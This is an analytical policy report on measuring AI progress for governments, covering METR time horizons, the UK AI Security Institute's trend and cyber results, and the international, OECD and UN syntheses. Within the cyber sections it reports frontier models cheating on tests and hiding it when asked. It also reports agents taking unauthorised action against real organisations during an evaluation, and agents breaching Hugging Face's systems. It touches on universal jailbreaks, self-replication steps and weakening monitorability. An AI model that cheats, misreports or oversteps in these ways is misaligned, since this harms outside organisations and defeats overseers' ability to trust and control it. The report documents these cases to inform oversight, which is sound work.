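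For research programming at one company, the tests overstate how much agents can do alone but show roughly how fast they are improving. A minister can therefore use them to judge the pace of improvement in such work, but not agents' current ability. Epoch AI found its speed-up in programming and mathematics, and the rate of improvement in other fields is an open question.

Forecasters who look at different evidence can reach opposite verdicts on the same scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI's speedup of research is running five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Eleven days later, Naam found the task lengths in that scenario more than 100 times too long. Both can be right, because AI can speed up research a great deal while people still supervise it closely. The scenario's success on research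 speedup is therefore not evidence that its task lengths are right.

### Better checks

A developer could settle much of this by saving a few hundred real requests, along with the files as they were at the time, and giving them to each new generation of agents. The mix of tasks would then stay fixed even if researchers changed what they delegated. The developer would have to keep the requests and their solutions out of training, and people would have to grade a random sample of the results, including those a classifier can't decide.

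Productivity trials need a different design. Researchers could randomly assign whole weeks, instead of single tasks, to be worked with or without AI, and count the accepted work at the end of each week. Developers could then run as many agents as they liked in their AI weeks, and would have fewer chances to hold back particular tasks. Many would still refuse to spend a week without AI, so researchers would probably have to pay them well to do it.

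Governments could also ask AI companies for the numbers. OpenAI has proposed that companies publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up AI development, and Naam wants Anthropic to match what OpenAI already publishes. The most useful table would show success rates by task length and kind of work, with and without human help, and include a note on whose working time is used to measure task length.

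## Publishing trends from a government's own tests: the UK Frontier AI Trends Report

A government that tests models itself can track trends without waiting for companies to publish their figures, but it must decide how much of what it learns to make public. For two years, the UK's AI Security Institute shared most of its results only within government and with AI companies. On 18 December 2025, it released a selection of them for general readers, according to *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), a summary by the technology trade association techUK. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute explained that the public needed data to navigate the extraordinary pace of development it was seeing. The UK government wrote in its factsheet that the findings would also inform policy and guide its work with developers.

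### How the institute built its charts

The institute had tested more than 30 models since November 2023. The models on its charts were released between 2022 and October 2025, so it must have tested the oldest ones after their release. Testing older models later is a good way to measure a trend, as long as old and new models get the same tasks.

For most charts, testers ran each model ten times on each task, calculated its success rate on each task, and averaged those rates. They then drew a line through the best result so far at each date, so the line can never fall.

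The error bars show how much the average might change with a different set of similar tasks. The institute divides the standard deviation of the tasks' success rates by the square root of the number of tasks. If a model always solves two of eight tasks and never solves the other six, its average is 25%, with a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Running each task 100 times instead of ten wouldn't shrink that error, because it comes from having only eight tasks.

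The horizontal axis shows each model's first release date, but for some models from before 2025 the institute tested a later version. Suppose a model could handle ten-minute tasks at release, a later version could handle 12.5-minute tasks, and a new model released two years after the first could handle 80-minute tasks. The true doubling time would be eight months, but plotting the later version's result at the original release date would give nine. The institute acknowledges that it may be underestimating the pace of improvement in places for this reason.

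### What the main series show

The UK AI Security Institute tracked several kinds of skill, and all of them improved quickly.

| Series | Earlier result | Later result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks | Just over 10% (early 2024) | 50% (2025) |
| Expert-level cyber tasks | No successes | First successes (2025) |
| Length of cyber task at 50% success | Under 10 minutes (early 2023) | Over an hour (mid-2025) |
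| Success on software tasks of more than an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Success on simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% (summer 2025) |
| Biology questions, relative to experts | 40% below (2022) | 60% above (2025) |

For the hour-long software tasks, the UK AI Security Institute gives an exact figure of 42% in its PDF edition.

The institute's list of milestones puts AI cyber skills at apprentice level in 2023 and expert level in 2025. Each date marks the first time a model completed a task at that level, not when models could do so reliably. In late 2023 the best models failed more than nine in ten attempts at apprentice tasks, and two years later they still failed half of their attempts at those tasks. A legislator would therefore be wrong to take "expert level" to mean that AI could do an expert's job.

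The institute estimated cyber task lengths with METR's time-horizon method, using experts' estimates of how long each task takes. It found that the lengths doubled roughly every eight months. The figures in the table are too heavily rounded to check this. Going from exactly ten minutes to exactly an hour in 28 months would mean a doubling time of almost 11 months, while going from six minutes to 68 would mean eight.

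Self-replication means a model copies itself onto other computers and keeps running there. The tests come from the institute's own benchmark, RepliBench, and the chart covers 11 of its 20 tasks. The tasks fall into four groups: getting a model's weights, getting computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping access. Models did best at early steps, such as getting money and computing power, and struggled with the later ones.

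An average score doesn't show this weakness. A model with success rates of 90%, 80%, 40% and 30% on four steps averages 60%, but if the steps are independent, it completes all four only about 9% of the time. Outside the test, it would also have to avoid being noticed. The rise from under 5% to over 60% is therefore good evidence that the component skills improved, but much weaker evidence about whether a model could replicate in the real world. At the time, the institute thought models were unlikely to succeed at that.

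The institute relied on other people's data for open models, which trailed closed models by four months on an index from the company Artificial Analysis and by up to eight months on METR's time horizons. The institute suggested that the gaps may differ because trailing developers tune their models more heavily for popular benchmarks, or because open models have more trouble with long tasks. Its 2026 study of open-weight models fits the second explanation, since it found them further behind on long cyberattacks than on short tasks.

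Both lags also depend on pairs of models, each made up of a closed model and the first open model to match it. A closed model that no open model has matched yet has no lag to count, so an average over the completed pairs can be too short. According to the summary, the gap has narrowed over two years, but in the institute's fuller account it narrowed until January 2025, and the trend since then depends on the test.

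### Reading the headlines

According to the institute's summary, AI models score up to 60% above its expert baseline in biology and chemistry. The 60% is relative to the experts' score, not a gap in percentage points. Experts scored 38% on the biology questions, so the best model scored about 61% (38 × 1.6) and still got roughly four in ten wrong.

The size of such a percentage improvement depends on the experts' score. On the chemistry questions, where experts scored 48%, a model with the same 61% would be only 27% better. The institute also reports that models do almost 90% better than experts at troubleshooting experiments. Experts scored 44% on that test, so the models scored about 83%.

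Both question sets had more than 280 open-ended questions. The experts had doctorates or experience the institute considered equivalent, such as four or more years in biosecurity policy. Someone who works on policy may know little about troubleshooting an experiment, so the experts' scores depend partly on who was included. AI models also graded the troubleshooting answers. If those graders give higher scores to answers written in the style of AI models, they exaggerate the models' lead. The institute was still working on how to validate the graders.

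The institute gave eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time for cyber task lengths. A shorter doubling time means faster growth, so the lengths were growing at least 2.8-fold a year. Reporting eight months as a central estimate would understate the growth the institute found.

The most misleading number is probably the one for safeguards. It measures how long testers took to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. They needed ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presented these times as evidence that "huge strides are being made".

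But two models are too few to establish a trend. The ten-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, and the institute found large differences between companies' safeguards even among models released at about the same time. The institute named neither model, so readers can't tell whether one company improved its safeguards 40-fold or two companies' safeguards differed. The institute called progress uneven and found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

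### Novices with an AI assistant

Officials worry about models answering biology questions mainly because a model might help someone without training do something dangerous. The institute tested this more directly by asking non-experts to write instructions for viral recovery, a lab procedure for producing live virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet (2.8 to 7.9, presumably a 95% interval).

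Odds of 4.7 to one against another group don't make success 4.7 times as likely. The effect depends on how well the internet group did:

| Internet only | With a model, at 4.7 times the odds |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 34% |
| 30% | 67% |
| 50% | 82% |

An official who wants to know how many more people could write a usable protocol therefore needs both groups' success rates, which the ratio doesn't include.

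A protocol had to score at least five out of ten on a rubric to count as feasible, because a lower score meant that an essential component was missing. The institute checked the rubric by having some of the protocols carried out in a laboratory. This shows that the instructions can work, but not that the novices who wrote them could have followed them.

In other internal studies, novices did succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The trends report gives no success rates for these studies, though the institute said it hoped to release more later. The link between heavier use and success is weak evidence about the model's effect, because diligent people may both use the model more and handle the equipment more carefully. A comparison with novices who had no model would be much more informative.

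### What anonymity and small budgets cost

The institute left the names of companies and models off its charts, which probably makes companies more comfortable giving it access. It also withheld details of dangerous tasks to prevent misuse.

Together these choices make the results nearly impossible to replicate. Outsiders can't run the tasks or check whether a model that did well on them also did well on METR's tasks. Withholding dangerous tasks is easy to defend, but the case for anonymity is weaker because the institute had already published named evaluations of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. In 2026 it named models routinely, and companies kept giving it access, in some cases with safeguards disabled. A second edition could name the older models, even if the institute kept the newest ones anonymous for a year.

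The published scores also understate what a determined attacker could get out of the same models, because the institute often couldn't fine-tune them, didn't give them as much computing power as would have been useful, and didn't always build a scaffold for each one. In one experiment, two weeks of work on a scaffold raised a model's success on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The institute's best scaffold also reached 25% success with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed.

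Cyber tests seem to underestimate models by a growing amount, which distorts the trend in a way that a constant shortfall would not. Working with the security company Irregular, AISI found that frontier models since November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than these tests usually allow. Earlier models had mostly stopped improving long before that. If testers keep the old limit, they will hold back the newest models most and underestimate how fast capabilities are improving.

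The institute warned against reading its report as a forecast, but wrote that people must take seriously the possibility that the trends will continue. Within five months, AI cyber capabilities had advanced further than an extrapolation of the report's trend would have suggested.

### The cyber doubling time in 2026

In May 2026 the institute revised its figures. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute had estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then far exceeded that trend.

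The eight-month and 4.7-month estimates cover different periods, so the drop does not necessarily mean that progress suddenly accelerated over one winter. The chart in the December report goes back to 2023 and earlier, while the February estimate starts when reasoning models appeared. An outside study by the research firm Lyptus Research, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, shows how much the choice of period can matter. The firm applied METR's method to cyber tasks with the help of ten security professionals.

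| Whose estimate | Skill | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | From about 2023 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| AISI, from METR's data | Software | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

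Lyptus got two very different doubling times from one study by changing the start date. Much of the institute's revision probably also comes from a different start date. Both the institute's figures and Lyptus's show faster cyber progress since 2024 than over the longer period, but the revision doesn't show that progress sped up again between November and February.

The May estimate uses a stricter standard than the main chart in the December report. It measures a model's 80% horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. A frontier starting from there would have reached about 27 minutes by April 2026 if it doubled every eight months, or about 39 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview, released that April, succeeded on every attempt at the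 institute's six longest tasks, each of which takes an expert at least eight hours.

At that point the suite could barely measure the models' abilities. Its longest task takes 12 hours, so the institute couldn't tell where Mythos Preview would start to fail. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six long tasks every time, and it solved the sixth as well when the institute removed the token limit. Without the limit, success rates were too high for the institute to calculate a time horizon.

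The token limit therefore keeps the series going. It also changes what the series measures, because a model can now score higher by using fewer tokens as well as by being better at hacking. According to AISI's summary, its later *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token limit also changes how fast frontier capabilities appear to improve.

Other errors look smaller. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. The institute had timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest, but it had few timings for the six longest tasks, which matter most for the strongest models.

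Results by difficulty tier show a similar pattern. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports results from a suite of 95 tasks in spring 2026. On expert-level tasks in the advanced part of that suite, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%. About a year earlier, any success at that level had been a milestone. However, the expert tasks may not be the same as those used in 2025, so the two results don't form a reliable trend line.

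### From short tasks to whole networks

The institute also used a harder kind of test called a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. In the 2025 report, models could increasingly find the first of nine flags in one range but rarely found the second or third.

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a corporate network. By May, a newer version of the same model had finished it in six of ten attempts. The newer version was also the first model to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system, and did so in three of ten attempts. Such improvement under a single model name is another reason to date results by the version tested.

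The institute then built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers didn't deliberately plant a way in. On 1 December 2026, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, from June, had never solved it.

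Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. Twelve successes in 12 attempts would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 78%, so the result is reliable for this network. But the model ran with its cyber safeguards off, no security team was there to respond, and a setup error gave it a head start. The institute had said in May that it planned to add active defences to its tests, which would better show how a real company would fare.

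Zero Energy is also a poor basis for estimating a growth rate. One model never solved it and the next ones always did, which would happen whether ability had grown slightly past the required level or far beyond it. In this respect, a single range is like a pass-fail test. Such a result can still justify action. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

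Cheating also complicates all these cyber results. In July 2026 the institute checked five frontier models and found that all of them cheated on its cyber tasks, and most didn't disclose it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The 2025 series predates that check. If cheating inflated success rates more for newer models, part of the measured progress came from cheating. The institute could find out by searching its old transcripts. For the trends report, it had already searched more than 2,700 of them for signs that models were deliberately underperforming, and found none.

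Testing has become riskier. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute published an incident report and tightened the security of its tests. Tighter isolation may be necessary, but it can remove tools or internet access that earlier models had, making new results harder to compare with old ones.

### Waiting for a second edition

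The institute promised regular editions of the trends report. By early December 2026, almost a year after the first, it had not announced a second, and its website still directed readers to the original. Instead, it has published updates on individual subjects, including several on cyber. Its 2026 posts don't extend the public series on biology questions or self-replication, which still end with models from 2025.

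Separate updates are quicker, and the May post would have been out of date by the time an annual report appeared. But they also let the institute choose which trends to update, and it may naturally favour those where something dramatic has just happened. A short table published twice a year, covering every series including those that hardly moved, would guard against this bias.

One new series concerns people's ability to supervise AI agents. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reports on the properties that let a monitor catch an agent doing something undesirable, which the institute has tracked while testing models before release. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. Governments may need this trend as much as capability trends, since a more capable agent is more dangerous if its mistakes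 are harder to catch.

AISI's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, explains how companies use AI to build AI and discusses what evidence, beyond what the institute's own tests can supply, would help governments and the public keep track. People still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, but the institute warns that faster progress could outpace its ability to measure capabilities and assess risks.

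Some of that evidence exists only inside companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it needs an outside check. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to its internal risk teams'. A government would need similar access at every leading developer to publish this trend as confidently as its cyber results.

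## Synthesising evidence for many governments: the International AI Safety Report

Few governments have that kind of access, and most have no testers. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in August 2025. Officials in these countries have to rely on other people's assessments of the published evidence. The International AI Safety Report provides one, and the OECD and the UN panel now each provide another.

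### Who writes it and who can change it

More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Yoshua Bengio chairs the team of over 30 people who write it. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. Senior academics, companies, civil-society groups and an advisory panel of government nominees then review a full draft, and the writers decide which comments to accept.

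The panel's members come from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. China is listed as a member, but the United States is not. Members give only technical feedback on the report, whereas governments approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summaries for policymakers line by line. A government can therefore object to a finding in the AI report but can't remove it. However, no government has committed itself to the findings, so they are easy to ignore.

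The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, but it suggests tracking performance on real-world tasks, the rate of algorithmic innovation, and the arrival of new kinds of capability. Its writers don't all agree. They include Sayash Kapoor, the critic of rapid-progress claims who welcomed METR's judgement tasks, and Anson Ho of Epoch AI. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers.

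### Other people's measurements

The UK AI Security Institute's trends report published measurements that nobody else had, but outsiders can't run the institute's tasks or see which models it tested. The Safety Report is easier to check, though Bengio and colleagues took no measurements of their own. Their 220-page report cites 1,451 references, according to the think tank BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and a sceptical reader can look most of them up.

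A synthesis can also set conflicting results side by side. Some studies found that developers with AI assistants finished certain tasks 20–30% faster, while METR's 2025 trial found that experienced programmers became 19% slower. An official who had read only one of these findings would have been misled.

But the International AI Safety Report's writers depend on what others publish. The UN panel notes that even government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and the report's writers have access to less.

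Combining sources can also produce inconsistent numbers. Bengio and colleagues write in one place that the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, and in another that it could grow roughly 3,000-fold if the current trend continues. That trend is fivefold growth a year, which comes to 125-fold after three years and about 3,000-fold after five. An official's forecast would differ by a factor of about 25 depending on which figure they quoted.

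### Editions and the age of the evidence

The report's editions are timed to AI summits rather than to model releases. The interim report came out for the Seoul summit in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 before the Paris summit, and the second on 3 February 2026, two weeks before the New Delhi summit.

The January 2025 edition was already out of date when it appeared. OpenAI had announced its model o3 after the writers finished the main text, so Bengio added a note. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin quotes a passage about o3's breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, including Bengio, had thought out of reach until recently.

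By the autumn, the chair and lead writers had decided that a yearly report was too slow. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) announced the first of two shorter Key Updates. In January, reasoning models had been a recent development with uncertain implications, but millions of people now used them daily. The table compares Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's figures with those the UN panel published in July 2026.

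| Test | Around January 2025 | Autumn 2025 | Mid-2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in over 100 fields) | 5% | 25% | 45% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 10% | 25% | 88% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 75% | 85% | 95% |

The two groups don't agree on every starting point. The UN panel gives 19% for FrontierMath in January 2025, almost twice the figure in the table. On GPQA Diamond, both gains are ten percentage points, but the second gain is nearly twice as large in log-odds.

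The second Key Update followed on 25 November 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025). The update covered safeguards and risk management, so it added little about capability trends. In AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, Bengio said the aim was to give decision-makers timely updates before the next full edition.

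Most of the delay comes from the gap between editions rather than the time spent writing each one. The February 2026 edition uses evidence published before December 2025, so its newest evidence was about two months old on release. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, time horizons grow about 1.4-fold in two months. If the next edition appears in February 2027, an official reading the current one that January will be using evidence about 14 months old, and at that rate time horizons will have grown about ninefold.

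Faster reviewing would therefore help much less than more frequent updates. The Key Updates were a good solution, but none appears to have been published between the February edition and early December 2026. In that time, METR's old task suite reached its limit, and new models far exceeded the British institute's cyber trend.

### "Reliably" and half an hour

Bengio and colleagues begin their list of recent developments by reporting that AI agents can now reliably complete some tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier.

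"Reliably" here means about four times in five. The International AI Safety Report later gives a success rate of around 80% for 30-minute tasks, citing the study by Kwa and colleagues, and its chart of task lengths uses the same rate, so the half hour is an 80% horizon. "Reliably" is an odd word for this, because the report also says that 80% is probably lower than many professions would need before leaving an agent to work alone.

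| Source of the figure | Success rate | Task length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety Report, opening list | 80% | About 30 minutes |
| Safety Report, later chapters | 50% | 2 to 2.5 hours |
| METR, Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 50% | About 5 hours |

The longest figure is ten times the shortest, though both describe AI in the same year. Lowering the success rate from 80% to 50% accounts for a factor of about five, and the newer model, Opus 4.5, accounts for the remaining factor of two. Opus 4.5 came out within weeks of the edition's cut-off, probably too late to be included in the edition's figures.

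Another figure in the edition looks doubtful. Bengio and colleagues write that models with a 50% success rate on 2.5-hour tasks succeed less than 25% of the time on four-hour tasks. But a METR-style curve that passes through 80% at 25 minutes and 50% at 2.5 hours gives about 41% at four hours. Either the sub-25% figure comes from few tasks, or performance declines more slowly with task length than they suggest.

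The choice of growth rate matters more for the years ahead. Bengio and colleagues use a doubling time of seven months and conclude that agents could complete tasks lasting several days by 2030. Starting from half an hour in December 2025, that rate gives tasks of about 64 hours, or eight working days, in January 2030. The doubling time of 131 days that METR published the month before the edition appeared gives more than 1,300 hours, or eight working months.

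### The path to 2030

The 2026 edition describes AI ability as "jagged", meaning that models do very well on some hard tasks and badly on some easy ones. In 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet a pop-up advertisement could disrupt an agent using a website. In one study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the US and 12% of those about Ethiopia. A single trend line averages over such differences, so it might describe an Ethiopian ministry's situation poorly.

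Earlier gains in AI capabilities came mostly from training larger models on more data. During 2025, a larger share came from post-training, in which developers refine a model after its initial training, for instance by rewarding correct answers in maths and programming. Models also improved when they used more computing power on each answer. A government that tracked only the size of training runs would have missed much of this progress.

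The edition also includes forecasts, one of which has already proved too low. In a Forecasting Research Institute study, experts gave even odds that models would score 55% on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. The 88% score reported by the UN panel, on a set that includes harder problems, came within months of the edition's release.

Forecasters also estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two, tripling the pace. AI forecasting experts put it at 20%, and generalist forecasters with strong records put it at 8%. The generalists raised their estimate to 18% when assuming that AI outperforms people on month-long research projects. METR later estimated a doubling of the pace at Anthropic, which might be as much as a tripling. That makes the 8% look too low, although METR's estimate covers only one company.

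### Acting early or late

Bengio and colleagues wrote for officials who face what the report calls the evidence dilemma. AI changes quickly, but evidence about its effects arrives slowly. A government that acts early may entrench a measure that doesn't work or does harm, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm.

Developers faced the same choice in 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out that the models would help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Acting early was fairly easy to justify in this case, since a company can relax a safeguard more easily than a government can undo a law.

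Jobs are a more difficult case. The UN panel cites a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, but almost no effect on employment in Denmark. A labour ministry may have to wait years for the studies to agree, but if it acts on the American figures now, it may be treating a problem its own country doesn't have.

Trend data show how much AI may change while researchers study its effect on jobs, though they can't establish what that effect is. If horizons double every seven months, they will grow about 11-fold during a two-year study. If they double every 131 days, they will grow about 48-fold, and the study will describe models that few people still use.

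Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes a way to act between the two extremes. Officials would agree in advance that certain capabilities or patterns of incidents trigger stricter controls, and would review the arrangements every three or six months. Xavier acknowledges that nobody has tested the full scheme. It would also need more recent figures than a yearly report can supply.

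The UN panel describes only one side of the dilemma, the risk that evidence will arrive too late to use. An official drafting a law also has to consider the drawbacks of acting too early.

### The OECD's scenarios and scales

The OECD has focused on the range of possible futures. It first considered scenarios for 2035, but experts it consulted questioned that date because AI could advance extremely rapidly, and asked for information about 2030 (OECD, 2025). The scenarios published in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) end in 2030 and draw on published research, expert interviews and extrapolated trends, using information up to October 2025. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio and colleagues) includes a version of these scenarios, with a historical comparison for each.

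| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress stalls | Does tasks that take people hours, with a lot of human support | Airliner speeds, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Does well-defined tasks that take people hours or days | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Does many professional digital tasks that take people a month | Computer chips under Moore's law |
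| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people in cognitive work | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The first scenario, in which progress stops after 2025, is already wrong. Progress could still stall, but it would leave AI at a higher level than the one in the table. In METR's new test results, the best models of November 2026 had reached the second scenario's task lengths, at about a working week. But in real research work, OpenAI's agents still failed most half-day tasks when left alone. Which scenario looks closest therefore depends on whether an official uses test results or records of real work.

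Hobbs and colleagues describe each scenario with the OECD's capability indicators, which more than 50 outside experts helped to develop. The nine indicators cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking, memory and learning, vision, physical manipulation, and robotic intelligence. Each has five levels, and level 5 is equivalent to human ability. The OECD placed the best AI of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on all nine.

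The nine scales make it possible to describe uneven progress. Hobbs and colleagues add eight variants of their scenarios, including a "forgetful AI" that is strong in most areas but learns poorly on the job, and a "digital-only AI" that can do little in the physical world. A ministry planning for care homes could draw quite different conclusions from the digital-only variant than one planning for tax offices.

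The OECD designed its indicators to track progress through regular updates, but they provide little trend data so far. The first ratings, published in mid-2025, described AI from late 2024, and the February 2026 scenarios still used them as their starting point. The scales are so coarse that the OECD would have to publish results for the separate skills within each indicator to show a year's progress.

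### The UN panel

The UN panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before a global meeting on AI governance in Geneva. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Its members serve as individuals and include scientists from the US, China, Russia and Iran. They aim for broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point.

The panel's mandate excludes military uses but covers far more than frontier capabilities, including education, farming, human rights and the environment. The Safety Report narrowed its scope in 2026 partly for this reason, dropping topics such as bias and copyright to concentrate on frontier risks.

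The panel does report rates of change, in charts reproduced from Epoch AI. The capability index rises by 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and 15.3 points a year afterwards. METR's time horizons double every 6.6 months until October 2024 (about 3.5-fold growth a year) and every 4.6 months afterwards (about 6.1-fold).

The caption doesn't give a success rate for the time horizons, but the scale runs up to four hours, which fits METR's 50% horizons. A minister who read about half-hour tasks in February and then saw this chart in July might think that AI had improved eightfold in five months, when much of the difference comes from using a different success rate.

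The next annual report is due in time for a second global meeting in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. The panel can issue short briefs between annual reports. The first came out on 21 September and was announced in the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It examined a breach that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The panel released the brief unedited so that world leaders meeting in New York could have it. This was quick for an international body, but the brief covers one incident and doesn't update the capability trend.

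### Cautious wording and shared sources

Consensus writing can leave a reader with little to act on. The January 2025 edition concluded that capabilities could advance "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly". A year later, Bengio and colleagues thought anything from a plateau to dramatic acceleration was plausible. Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities for their four scenarios, so a finance ministry can't use them to decide how much to spend on preparing for each.

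The writers would reply that the evidence doesn't support anything narrower. The experts the OECD consulted had low confidence in their own predictions, and the FrontierMath forecast shows how wrong a precise number can prove. Xavier argues that officials should instead look for policies that would work in several scenarios. This approach suits cheap measures such as better monitoring, but it is less suited to an expensive programme that is worthwhile only if progress accelerates.

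Caution about past progress is harder to defend than caution about the future. The UN panel writes that AI progress is "potentially accelerating", but according to the title of the chart next to this text, capabilities have improved nearly twice as fast since April 2024. The panel's summary gives a doubling time of four to seven months. That range covers growth from 3.3-fold to eightfold a year and doesn't show that the faster rate is more recent. The panel could have given both rates with their dates and expressed uncertainty only about future progress.

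The Safety Report, the OECD and the UN also share people and evidence. Hobbs and colleagues thank nine outside experts for substantial contributions, and seven of the nine either chaired or advised the 2026 Safety Report. All three publications take their task-length trend from METR's measurements, so if each reports that task lengths are doubling every few months, they are repeating one finding rather than confirming it independently.

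Bengio and colleagues had little choice but to rely on METR's data, because no other group had measured task lengths over six years. They warn that METR's tasks are tidier than real software work, and call their own report a static snapshot of a rapidly moving field.

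## Presenting a rate of change to legislators

Few legislators will read a 220-page synthesis. Most get a page from an adviser or a sentence from a minister. How useful a growth rate is to them depends on what they have to decide.

Some decisions hardly depend on the pace of AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), recommends that governments fund research and training steadily whatever they believe about timelines, because stopping and restarting is expensive. It also recommends basing security measures on what models have demonstrably done, and labour policy on observed effects such as job losses. But retraining schemes take years to set up, so a ministry that waits for job losses to start one will be late. The pace of AI matters most for decisions like this, which take a long time to have any effect.

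### How far AI moves while a bill passes

Suppose a law takes 24 months from first draft to the day it applies. The table shows how much the length of task models can complete would grow in that time, and over one and five years, at three doubling times. These are the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 figure for cyber tasks (eight months), the figure ministers gave businesses in April 2026 (four months), and a figure from press reports of METR's November tests (3.6 months).

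| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 24 months | Growth in 60 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 8-fold | 181-fold |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 64-fold | 33,000-fold |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 100-fold | 104,000-fold |

The projections in the last column are too extreme to plan around, since at the fastest rate a one-hour task becomes a 50-year project, but those in the 24-month column are enough to cause problems.

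Suppose the drafters want the law to cover only models well beyond today's, and set the threshold at ten times the current task length. If task length doubles every eight months, the best models reach the threshold in month 27, soon after the law starts to apply. If it doubles every four months, they reach it in month 13. Open-weight models that stay four to seven months behind would pass it by month 20, so the law would cover models that anyone can download from the day it applies.

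If the drafters instead set the threshold at 64 times the current length and progress slowed to a doubling every eight months, no model would reach it until month 48, and the law would have no effect for its first two years. A fixed number is defensible if the drafters are fairly sure that task length will grow about eightfold, but risky if the growth could be anything from 8-fold to 100-fold.

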